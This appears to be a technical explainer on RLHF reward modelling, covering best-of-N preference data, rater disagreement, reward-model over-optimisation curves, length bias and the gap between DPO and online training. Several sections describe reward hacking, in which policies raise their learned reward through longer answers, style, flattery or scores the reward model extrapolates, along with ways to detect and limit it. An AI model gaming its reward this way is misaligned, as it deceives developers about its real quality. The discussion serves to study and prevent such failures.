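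A common way to make pairs more distinct is to sample several answers, pick the best, and pair it with a random one or with the worst. In a second paper, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026), Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar worked out what a reward model learns from such pairs. In the simplest case, the chosen answer is the best of $N$ and the rejected one is a separate random draw. If $u$ is the fraction of the model's answers that a given answer beats, the learned reward is

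$$r(u) = (N-1)\log u + \text{constant}.$$

The order of the answers is correct for any $N$, but the gaps between them grow with $N$. The gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median is 0.6 for $N = 2$ and 8.8 for $N = 16$. A developer who changes $N$ has to set β again, because the gap depends on $N$ as well as on how strongly people prefer one answer. When the chosen and rejected answers come from the same group of $N$, as they do in practice, the Bradley–Terry model no longer fits exactly, but the result approaches this simpler case as $N$ grows.

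Pairs with larger gaps make the order easier to learn from little data, but they cover a narrower range of comparisons. In simulations, a large $N$ was more accurate when there were few pairs, but with 131,072 pairs, $N = 2$ beat $N = 8$ by up to ten points. On UltraFeedback, with a reward model in place of human judges, 2,048 pairs at $N = 16$ worked as well as 8,192 pairs at $N = 2$, and a large $N$ never became worse than a small one. Pairing the best answer with the worst instead of a random one helped when there were few pairs.

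Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large $N$ when labels are scarce, but whether this saves effort depends on how people find the best answer. They say it takes at most $\log_2 N$ comparisons, but that is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament. The tournament takes $N-1$ comparisons, or 15 for sixteen answers. At that rate, 2,048 pairs would take 30,720 comparisons, far more than the 8,192 they were meant to replace. A large $N$ saves human effort only if choosing the best of sixteen takes less work than four ordinary comparisons, which may be true for images but is unlikely for long answers.

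The quality of the sampled answers also matters. The learned gap between two answers grows faster with $N$ if many of the model's answers fall between them in quality. For safety training, this suggests including many answers that fall between harmful and acceptable. In PKU-SafeRLHF, accuracy rose when Pukdee and colleagues made low-scoring answers more common and fell substantially when they made high-scoring ones more common. On grade-school mathematics, adding more of the highest-scoring answers also reduced accuracy, because the useful comparisons were between correct answers and plausible mistakes.

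### Disagreement and the number of labels

If raters disagree, no reward model can predict all their labels. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Suppose the share of people who prefer the more popular answer is $m$ on every pair. Two people then agree with probability $m^2+(1-m)^2$, which is 73% if $m$ is 84%. A reward model that always sided with the majority would match a single person's label 84% of the time. But if people were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement would also be 73%, and the best possible accuracy would be only 73%. With 73% agreement, the limit always lies between these two figures, so a reward model with 72% accuracy on such labels might be close to the limit or about 12 points below it. Researchers could estimate the limit by collecting several labels per pair on a small test set.

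Filtering can make agreement look better than it is. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The raw labels scored 0.489. They then kept the three most similar judgements of each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs on which even these differed by more than two points, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs with an average preference near zero raised it to 0.878. Keeping the most similar judgements would raise agreement even among people answering at random, so the final figure doesn't measure how well people agree.

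Cleaner labels can still be useful. Wang and colleagues note that 70-billion-parameter models trained on HH-RLHF or two other public datasets scored at most 60% on the harder chat comparisons in RewardBench, where guessing gives 50%. A similar model trained on the original HelpSteer2 ratings exceeded 80%. But removing disputed pairs also removes evidence about where people really differ, and the reward model will still give those answers different scores. The developer should read some of the disputed pairs before deleting them, because careless labels call for better instructions or different raters, while a real difference in taste calls for a decision about whose preferences the model should follow.

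With a fixed number of labels, spreading them over new pairs is usually better than repeating them. If each label is right 84% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of three is right 93% of the time. That majority label carries about 0.64 bits of information, while single labels on three different pairs carry 1.09 bits in total. Repeating labels makes more sense when new answers are expensive to produce, or when the developer keeps all three votes to measure the strength of the preference.

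Averaging cannot remove errors that raters share, such as a preference for long or confident answers. In the Nvidia data, people preferred the second answer on 41.6% of pairs and the first on 36.5%. This may be because they had read the second answer more recently, or because stronger models had written more of the second answers. Showing the answers in random order prevents the reward model from learning a bias toward one position, but it does not prevent the model from learning a preference for length, which does not depend on order.

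## Fitting the reward model and finding its limits

During reinforcement learning, the reward model replaces the people who made the comparisons and scores many more answers than they did. The reward model for Nemotron-Cascade, a family of open reasoning models that Nvidia described in December 2025, was trained on 82,000 preference pairs. In the RLHF stage, the policy then generated eight answers to each of 128 prompts at each of about 800 steps, or roughly 800,000 unlabelled answers in total. A developer needs to know how far to trust the reward model's scores for unlabelled answers.

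### Building the reward model

In *Nemotron-Cascade*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a 72-billion-parameter chat model. They added the usual scoring layer and trained the model with the Bradley–Terry loss, using 256 pairs per update. One pass over the data worked better than several.

About 46,000 of the pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, two public datasets of human judgements. Wang and colleagues generated the rest with language models. If a strong model writes all the good answers and a weak one all the bad ones, the reward model can rank them correctly just by recognising the strong model's style. To avoid this, they had the stronger model write the bad answers. They gave it a slightly off-topic version of the prompt, then paired its answer with the original prompt. Just asking a strong model for subtly wrong answers did not work.

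They also compared several starting models on RewardBench, the set of test pairs from the previous section.

| Starting model | RewardBench | Harder chat pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 91.98 | 85.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 14B | 93.22 | 87.72 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 93.56 | 89.04 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72B | 95.15 | 89.69 |
| WorldPM, 72B | 94.08 | 86.40 |
| Qwen3, 14B, without reasoning | 91.72 | 87.94 |

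WorldPM, a Qwen2.5 model already trained on about 15 million preference pairs, led early in training, but the ordinary 72B model overtook it. Qwen3-14B, a newer model that can reason before it answers, did slightly worse than the older model of the same size. Wang and colleagues suspect its makers tuned it more for mathematics and code than for general preferences. Being a better policy may therefore not make a model a better starting point for a reward model, and may make it a worse one.

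### Why held-out accuracy is not enough

Developers usually check a reward model by setting some comparisons aside before training and counting how often the model gives the preferred answer in them the higher score. They should split the data by prompt, so that no prompt appears in both the training set and the held-out set. Disagreement among raters limits the accuracy any model can reach.

This check measures accuracy on the kind of answers that people compared, but reinforcement learning changes the answers. Suppose one answer in 10,000 opens with a peculiar phrase that adds 10 to its score, and all other answers score 0. Among 10,000 held-out pairs, about two will contain the phrase, so the phrase can change the measured accuracy by at most 0.02 percentage points. But with a KL penalty of β = 1, the optimal policy multiplies the weight of those answers by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and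 uses the phrase 69% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference model is then only 5.7 nats.

Average accuracy can also hide a common error, a bias toward longer answers. Suppose people prefer the longer answer in 60% of pairs. A reward model that is right on 90% of those pairs and on 52.5% of the others has an overall accuracy of 75%, but it does little better than chance when people prefer the shorter answer. Reporting accuracy separately for the two kinds of pair would expose the problem.

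Wang and colleagues found that reward models with low RewardBench scores usually produced poor policies, but the model with the highest score did not always produce the best one. They think RewardBench no longer separates good reward models well, since most score above 90, and that how easily the policy can exploit the reward model's errors matters more at that level.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found weak but more reassuring evidence that reward models with the same held-out loss were about equally robust to optimisation, whether they had reached that loss through more parameters or more data. Their result may differ from RewardBench's because they tested on answers from the policy they went on to optimise, while RewardBench uses answers from other models. A few hundred comparisons between answers from the developer's own policy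 are therefore probably a better guide than a public leaderboard, and the developer should collect new ones as the policy changes.

### Matching the prompts to the reward model

Wang and colleagues report that RLHF often became unstable, and sometimes collapsed, when its prompts were unlike those in the reward model's training data, because the scores became misleading. They therefore took their RLHF prompts from the preference data. They also found that larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers better.

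They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, for which a program could give a more reliable reward in a later stage. In an early experiment that kept the mathematics prompts, performance on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the mathematics competition, dropped by 2%. Even with the final set of prompts, the 8-billion-parameter model that can answer with or without reasoning fell from 70.8 to 50.1 during RLHF on IFEval, which tests whether answers obey exact instructions, such as a word limit. Wang and colleagues explain that the reward model gives higher scores to qualities that people like, which can conflict with strict instructions, and that the training prompts resembled those in IFEval. Training on prompts similar to a test's therefore does not prevent a drop in performance when the reward leaves out something the test measures.

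Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon (2026) had similar trouble in *Rufus-Air* with Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model with 8 billion parameters. They first used it to score existing answers from three preference datasets.

| Dataset | Mean score, preferred | Mean score, rejected | Gap | Mean tokens, preferred | Mean tokens, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena Human Preference | 17.06 | 12.08 | 4.98 | 1,055 | 624 |
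| HelpSteer3 | 9.60 | 2.95 | 6.65 | 439 | 373 |
| HH-RLHF | −4.23 | −8.41 | 4.18 | 79 | 73 |

Training the policy on HelpSteer3 prompts raised the reward slowly and made scientific reasoning and instruction following worse, even though the reward model separated good from bad answers most clearly on that dataset. Chang and colleagues concluded that the reward model could not reliably score answers to such varied and complex prompts. They settled on HH-RLHF, which had the smallest gap between good and bad answers, after filtering out examples with empty or broken answers. The unfiltered version had damaged coding and instruction following.

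Nvidia took its RLHF prompts from preference data that included HelpSteer3. Strict instruction following got worse there too, but scores on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, rose by about three points. Nvidia had trained its reward model on HelpSteer3, and the model was nine times larger. Either difference could explain why scientific reasoning did not suffer. Whether prompts are suitable therefore seems to depend on the reward model scoring the answers, so a short training run is a better test than inspecting the prompts.

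### What feature coverage guarantees

The training prompts must also be varied enough for the policy to do well on new prompts. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) give conditions under which it does so in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They describe each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ by a list of features $\phi(x,a)$ and assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these features, with both features and weights bounded. Their policy has the form of the exact solution from the first section, with adjustable weights in place of the true ones.

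For $n$ training prompts, let $V_S$ be the covariance matrix of the features, which records how they vary among the policy's answers to each prompt, averaged over prompts. The main assumption is that the features of any answer to any prompt satisfy

$$\phi(x,a) = V_S\,b(x,a) + \rho(x,a), \qquad \|\rho(x,a)\| \le \varepsilon_n,$$

where $\varepsilon_n$ shrinks at least as fast as $1/n$. The term $V_S\,b$ is the part of the features that the training answers cover, and $\rho$ is the remainder. For example, if no answer in training ever cites a source, training cannot teach the policy how much citations are worth, and $\rho$ stays large for any prompt that calls for them.

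Under these assumptions, the bound on the gap between the trained policy and the best one shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of prompts, so four times as many prompts halve it. The rate does not depend on the number of features, but the bound gets worse if some features barely vary in training.

The theorem assumes coverage and does not show how to achieve it. The only tests were simulations with a few dozen features. Li and colleagues also assume that training uses the true reward, so their result does not cover faulty reward models. Adding more varied prompts may help the policy generalise, but it may also produce responses that the reward model cannot score reliably. It is safer to collect comparisons on the new prompts first.

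### Measuring over-optimisation

Even on suitable prompts, training for too long against a fixed reward model makes the answers worse. Measuring when this happens would require people to judge answers from many checkpoints, so Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as the "gold" standard. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these labels and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised answers against each proxy, using both best-of-n sampling and PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score.

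One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. Among ten answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter policy, a weak proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among a hundred, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. True quality, as measured by the gold score, fell as the proxy score rose. The pattern is less regular on some prompts, and among 30,000 answers to this one, the proxy's top-scoring answer was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55. But averages over many prompts followed smooth curves.

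Gao and colleagues wrote the curves in terms of $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where the KL divergence is between the optimised policy and the starting one. With the starting policy's average gold score set to zero, the curves are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d).$$

The fitted constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ for each method and each reward model. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the β that sets the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, about 6 nats, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000 answers, about 10 nats. That prediction is much better evidence for the formula than a good fit to data they had already seen.

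### Where the curve peaks

Setting the slope of the reinforcement learning curve to zero gives its peak:

$$\frac{dR_{\text{RL}}}{dd} = \alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}.$$

At the peak, the gold score is $\beta d^*$. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, $d^* = e^{1.5} \approx 4.48$, and the KL divergence at the peak is $(d^*)^2$, or about 20 nats.

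| KL, in nats | d | Gold score | Share of the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 56% |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.52 | 85% |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.71 | 95% |
| 20 | 4.47 | 1.79 | 100% |
| 40 | 6.32 | 1.66 | 93% |
| 80 | 8.94 | 1.11 | 62% |
| 148 | 12.17 | 0.01 | 0% |

By 148 nats, the policy is no better than when it started, although its proxy score has probably been rising all along. The peak is fairly flat, and stopping early loses less of the gain than stopping late. Stopping at a quarter of the best KL keeps 85% of the gain, while continuing to four times the best KL keeps only about 61%. These percentages hold for any α and β, because substituting $u = d/d^*$ turns the formula into $R/R^* = u(1-\log u)$, where $R^*$ is the score at the peak.

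The position of the peak depends heavily on the constants. With α = 1, the peak is at 41 nats when β is 0.35, 20 nats when β is 0.4, and 7 nats when β is 0.5. A developer therefore cannot calculate a safe KL from constants measured on someone else's model. The formula also fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope becomes infinite.

For best-of-n sampling, the peak is at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, the peak is at $d = 2.5$, a KL divergence of $d^2 = 6.25$ nats, which takes about 1,400 answers per prompt to reach. Few developers would draw so many, so best-of-n rarely goes far past its peak unless the reward model is poor.

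KL is not comparable across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same improvement. They attribute this to best-of-n searching close to the starting policy, while each reinforcement learning step modifies the policy from the previous step. When they plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold score.

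### What moves the peak

Larger reward models had a lower fitted β, so policies optimized against them could improve for longer before declining. More comparisons also helped, though reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 performed close to chance. Four training passes over the same 2,000 comparisons didn't improve the gold score, but one pass over 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.

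Surprisingly, policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL, although the larger one started with better answers and gained less. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes, and they warn that a more capable policy might manipulate a reward model in ways that theirs could not.

A KL penalty did not improve the trade-off either. It allowed a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence from the initial policy, but the gold score depended only on that divergence. The penalty therefore worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

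The fit to the amount of data was less tidy, and Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, set out to find a formula for it. In a simplified model where the true scores of answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, they proved that $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ nats can raise the average score by at most

$$s\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

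where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If the budget is much larger than the logarithm, there is not enough data to make use of it. With 100,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, the logarithm is 7.6 nats. Doubling the comparisons adds only 0.7 nats and raises the largest possible gain by about 4%.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on up to 300,000 of its judgements. The best gold score was nearly linear in $\sqrt{\log M}$. But for the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fitted almost equally well (an $R^2$ of 0.990 against 0.992), and slightly better when the labels contained noise. The experiment gives good evidence that returns to data diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. It also covered only best-of-n and direct reweighting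 of sampled answers. Since PPO uses KL less efficiently, 7.6 nats would be a poor limit for a PPO run.

Overoptimization also occurs in methods that train without a separate reward model, such as DPO. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied these methods in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, using GPT-4 as the judge. The formula used for reinforcement learning also fit these methods' win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL.

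All these experiments leave out the errors human raters make. If raters prefer convincing wrong answers to awkward correct ones, a gold model trained on their ratings will score answers the same way, and its score may keep rising after the answers have become worse. Answer quality could therefore peak earlier than the gold model's score does.

### Why the true score falls

Random error in the reward model would waste effort, but it should not by itself make answers worse. Suppose the proxy score is the true score plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then selecting answers whose proxy score is $t$ above average raises the true score by

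$$t\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{true score})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The true score still rises whenever the proxy score does, so this cannot explain a peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers outside the reward model's training range. For example, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, the reward model may give ever higher scores to answers far longer than any in that data. They associate β with this kind of failure, which fits their finding that β falls as reward models grow.

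A detail in the proof by Aouad and colleagues supports this explanation. Their ideal reward model gives each answer its expected true score, given the comparisons, so an answer the data gives no information about gets an average score. A policy's average learned reward then equals its average true reward, so raising one cannot lower the other, and performance levels off when the data runs out. Real reward models can do harm because they give confident scores to answers they have no information about.

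One remedy for reward hacking is to train several reward models and trust a high score only if they agree. Aouad and colleagues cite evidence that such ensembles, and other ways of lowering uncertain scores, reduce the damage. But the models usually learn from the same comparisons, so they can share the same mistakes. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found in 2023 that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

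Fresh labels correct the reward model on the outputs the policy now produces. Gao and colleagues calculated that if training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, the final gold score rises by $\beta d\log k$. In the example above, four stages would raise the peak score from 1.8 to 4.3. The calculation, which nobody had tested, is probably too optimistic because it assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

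### Length and other exploited errors

Length is the best-documented example of a reward error that a policy exploits. People often prefer a longer answer because it contains more, and a reward model can learn to score length itself highly. In the Arena data above, the preferred answers were on average 69% longer than the rejected ones.

Wang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of different sizes. With the 7B reward model, the policy raised its reward largely by writing longer answers, but answer length was much more stable with the 72B model. On the ArenaHard chat test, the policy trained with the 7B reward model scored noticeably lower after a correction for length and other aspects of style. The policy trained with the 72B model had the highest corrected score and was also about 3% more accurate on AIME25.

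Training with the small reward model tended to collapse, so the researchers tried several ways to stabilise it. The results are from the best checkpoint before each run collapsed.

| Measures, each added to those above | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, corrected for style | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small KL penalty | 350 | 46.63 | 43.05 | 52.55 |
| Loss averaged within each answer first | 550 | 48.71 | 46.60 | 53.23 |
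| Rewards limited to between −1 and 1 | 950 | 50.78 | 45.76 | 51.20 |

To limit the rewards, they expressed each score as a number of standard deviations from its group's average and applied the tanh function. An answer one standard deviation above average receives 0.76 and one 2.5 above receives 0.99, so an extremely high score has little extra influence. This let the run continue for 400 more steps and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by two points, but the corrected score and AIME25 both fell. The differences are small and come from single runs, but they suggest that much of the last improvement was in style and that a stable run can still exploit the reward. With the 72B reward model, results were as good or slightly better without these measures.

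Chang and colleagues noticed that answers grew longer over earlier training without becoming correspondingly more useful. In the final RLHF stage, they therefore subtracted a penalty that grew linearly with length from the reward of over-long answers, but only if the original reward was positive. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. Scores on the other benchmarks they monitored during the run changed by at most 1.3 points.

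The result is encouraging, but there was no matching run without the penalty, so it's unclear how much the penalty contributed. Also, the zero of a reward model's scale is arbitrary, so whether a long answer is penalized depends partly on where training happened to put the zero. Basing the penalty on the difference in reward between answers to the same prompt would avoid this problem.

Correcting for length may also fail to prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov and colleagues added a length correction to direct preference training and found that it changed the trade-off between KL and win rate but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse. A policy that can no longer gain by writing more can still gain from flattery, formatting or a confident tone.

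A reward model cannot penalise faults in text that the developer doesn't show it. In Nemotron-Cascade, the reward model scored only the final answer, so it could not penalise reasoning that switched between languages. Wang and colleagues added a rule that gave any response to an English prompt the lowest reward in the batch minus 10 if it contained non-English text. Such rules work well for errors that a program can detect, but each one addresses only a fault that somebody has already noticed.

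### Warning signs and when to stop

The clearest warning that a policy is exploiting the reward model's errors is that the learned reward rises while evaluations independent of that model show no improvement. Chang and colleagues tracked scores on held-out prompts during training, which can show whether the policy has merely learned its training prompts. But the scores came from the same reward model used to train the policy, so they would also rise if the policy were exploiting that model's errors. People are the best judges, but a second reward model trained on different comparisons is a cheaper check between human evaluations.

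Developers should plot answer length, which is easy to track, on the same chart as the reward. If both rise together, they can compare old and new answers of similar length to see whether anything else has improved. A widening gap between ordinary and style-corrected win rates also suggests that some of the gains come from length or style. Tests of exact instruction-following, mathematics and safety can reveal damage that the reward does not measure, as IFEval did for Nvidia. Developers can also check whether the policy's answers now score higher than almost every answer that people compared. If they do, the reward model is extrapolating.

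The developer should save checkpoints regularly and have judges compare each checkpoint's answers with the starting model's, on prompts outside the training set and without knowing which model wrote which answer. Gao and colleagues found that, without a KL penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so checkpoints evenly spaced in steps are roughly evenly spaced in $d$. The first few comparisons should show clear gains. Training should stop if two comparisons in a row show no further gain, or if an important ability falls below a limit set in advance.

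Judges can rarely locate the peak exactly. In the worked example, the scores at 10 and 20 nats differ by only 0.09, which on the Bradley–Terry scale means people would prefer the later checkpoint about 52% of the time. Measuring that advantage to within two percentage points takes about 2,400 comparisons. When several checkpoints are too close to separate, the developer should keep the earliest, because overshooting the peak does more harm than stopping short of it.

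## Choosing between direct fitting and reinforcement learning

A developer who has collected comparisons can skip the reward model and fit the policy directly with DPO, which needs no sampling during training and no reinforcement learning algorithm to tune. Researchers call this offline training, because the answers are fixed in advance. In online training, the policy writes new answers and something else, usually a reward model, scores them. Online training takes more compute and usually gives better results, even when the reward model has learned from the same comparisons. The reason for this surprising result determines when online training is worth the extra compute.

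### Deriving DPO

The exact solution from the first section gives the best policy for a known reward. DPO uses the formula in reverse, to find the reward for which a given policy would be the best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels from the difference between two scores. Putting the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ turns the reward-model loss into a loss on the policy:

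$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The quantity $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the policy's implicit reward. In the earlier three-answer example, the optimal policy at β = 1 raised answer C from 0.2 to 0.53 and lowered answer A from 0.5 to 0.18. The implicit rewards are 0.97 for C and −1.03 for A, which differ by 2, the same as the gap between their true rewards.

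The loss depends only on how the two probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose a good answer and a bad one both start at 0.20, and training lowers them to 0.10 and 0.01. At β = 1, the loss on this pair falls from 0.69 to 0.10, although the good answer is now half as likely as before. The 0.29 of probability that the two answers lost has gone to answers that nobody compared, and the loss has no term for those. If all of it went to a single nonsensical answer that started at 0.001, the policy's KL divergence from the reference model would be 1.55 nats.

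*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) describes this failure in a model that turns requests about sound into equaliser settings. With a weak KL penalty, offline DPO often produced settings in an invalid format. GRPO, training online, avoided this problem because every malformed answer it sampled received a reward of −1. The comparison is not quite fair to DPO, since the format check gave GRPO information that the fixed preference pairs did not contain.

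### Why online training should not help

When the reward comes from a model fitted to the same comparisons, online training has no such extra source of information. The reward model is a function of the comparisons, and the policy's own samples contain no human judgements. The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, implies that processing the comparisons cannot add information about what people prefer. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* that the usual explanation from reinforcement learning therefore does not apply, because an agent exploring a game gets true scores for its new moves, while a policy in RLHF gets only the reward model's estimates.

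Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that the two methods can give identical policies. Suppose the reward model can represent exactly the same scoring functions as the policy's log probabilities. Fitting either one to the comparisons then minimises the same loss over the same set of functions, so both fits arrive at the same function. Reinforcement learning next looks for the policy closest to the distribution proportional to $e^{r}$, where $r$ is the fitted reward, and the directly fitted policy already is that distribution.

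This holds for any number of comparisons, whatever answers they cover, but it assumes that every optimisation reaches its exact optimum. The simplest version also replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for spreading probability widely. The version with a reference model further assumes that the policy network can represent the best possible solution of the DPO loss.

Swamy and colleagues also analyze SPIN, a method that treats each demonstration as the preferred answer and a sample from the current model as the rejected one. They show that a simple variant of SPIN has the same expected update as SFT. Lowering the probability of the model's own samples without distinguishing between them has no average effect because the probabilities must sum to one, so sampling can help only if the samples receive different scores.

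### The summarisation experiments

In practice the two methods did not perform equally well. Swamy and colleagues compared them using the Reddit summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues and Pythia models of 1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on demonstrations and then trained one copy with DPO on about 93,000 human comparisons. They also trained a reward model from the same checkpoint and comparisons, which differed from the policy only in its last layer.

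For the online version, the policy generated 25 summaries for every prompt. The reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new preference pair. The researchers then ran DPO on these pairs with the same settings as before, changing only the training data. This is a mild form of online training, because the policy generated all its summaries in one batch before training rather than continuously during it. GPT-4o judged the results on 600 test prompts.

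Online DPO clearly outperformed offline DPO with the same number of updates. When Swamy and colleagues repeated the comparison with smaller and smaller fractions of the human data, the gap stayed at roughly 10 to 12 percentage points of win rate. A poor baseline probably doesn't explain the gap, since they spent a long time tuning offline DPO and its scores were well above those in earlier papers.

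An online round also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO, and improved it more than a second pass over the human comparisons did. This result is harder to interpret because the online round penalized departures from the DPO policy, not from the original SFT model. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, warn that moving the reference in this way compounds the reward. In the three-answer example, two exact rounds at β = 1 would end at the optimum for β = 0.5. Part of the improvement may therefore come from letting the policy move further from the SFT model. This probably doesn't explain all of it, because Swamy and colleagues also computed a training objective that includes a KL penalty, and the extra round improved that too. The online run that began from the SFT model avoids this problem because it used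 the same reference as offline DPO.

### Testing the explanations

Swamy and colleagues then looked for the assumption that fails. They tested several explanations, some from other researchers.

| Proposed cause of the gap | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Extra samples make the fitting problem easier, even if they add no information | Add prompts from the SFT data, nearly tripling the online pairs | Almost no further gain |
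| Reward models make better use of varied data than policies do | Replace the human data with pairs of SFT samples that GPT-4o labelled | An online round after DPO still helped |
| Reward models generalise better to unfamiliar answers | Compare explicit and implicit rewards on held-out pairs and in best-of-n sampling | The explicit reward was better at both |

Some of these tests are less decisive than they look. Tripling the online pairs shows that more samples add little once there are 93,000 prompts, but the first 93,000 may have made the fitting easier. Shusheng Xu and colleagues argued in 2024 that offline training faces a harder optimisation problem, and Swamy and colleagues reply that they used the same optimiser for both methods. That rules out a difference between DPO and PPO as the cause, but DPO itself may still work better on some pairs than on others.

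In the experiment with GPT-4o labels, when the offline pairs came from the SFT model, online DPO starting from that model only matched offline DPO. Swamy and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the reward model just relabelled the same kind of sample. But if online DPO's advantage in the main run came from using a reward model, it should have appeared here too. The result fits better with the view that the main online run did better because its pairs came from the policy itself, while the human comparisons were between answers from various older models.

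In the third test, an ordinary reward model predicted held-out preferences best, followed by a policy's log probabilities and then DPO's implicit reward. Using each reward to choose the best of many sampled summaries gave the same order. The explicit reward model had therefore learned more from the same comparisons, but these results don't show how.

### Easier to judge than to write

Swamy and colleagues propose a generation–verification gap as the explanation, meaning that judging an answer is simpler to learn than producing a good one. In their maze example, a reward model needs to learn only that a path must reach the goal and must not cross a wall, and a few varied examples of good and bad paths can be enough for this. A policy has to learn the right turn in every cell. If the comparisons include no paths through one corner of a 400-cell maze, the policy can't learn the turns there from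 them, but a reward model that has learned the two rules can still score a path through that corner. Reinforcement learning then uses those scores to find the right turns.

In the equivalence theorem, the reward model and the policy come from equally large sets of functions, so neither should need more data than the other. Swamy and colleagues argue that their data needs can still differ in practice, because large neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples. If the reward is simple, the reward model can learn it from relatively few examples. Reinforcement learning then only has to search the policies that are optimal for some simple reward, while DPO searches all policies.

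Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, show what makes the policy's task more complicated. A reward model scores finished answers, but a policy chooses one token at a time, so it has to learn what each token is worth given everything that might follow. For a token that does not end the answer, this value is

$$q^*(y_t) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\,e^{q^*(s)/\beta},$$

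where $s$ is the next token, and for the last token it is simply the reward. Suppose that after a certain opening word the reference model writes an ending worth 2 one time in ten and an ending worth 0 otherwise. At β = 1 the word is worth log(0.9 + 0.1 × 7.39), or about 0.49. If the reference model wrote the good ending one time in five, the same word would be worth 0.82. The reward has not changed, but the policy's target has, because it mixes the reward with the habits of the reference model.

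There is some evidence that summaries are easier to judge than to write. Reward models much smaller than the policy chose among its summaries almost as well as reward models the same size as the policy, and much larger ones did no better.

Swamy and colleagues also predicted that if the gap in difficulty causes the advantage of online training, removing the gap should remove the advantage. They tested this in two ways. First, they asked for summaries of only two words, so that writing involves almost no planning. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training pairs. An online round after DPO improved the win rate by at most about 1 percentage point. Second, they replaced preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words a summary shares, in the same order, with a reference summary written by a person. A scorer for this reward would in effect have to store the reference summaries, and anything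 that stored them could also write them out. The online round did not improve the score, but another pass of offline DPO raised it slightly, so the policy had not reached a ceiling.

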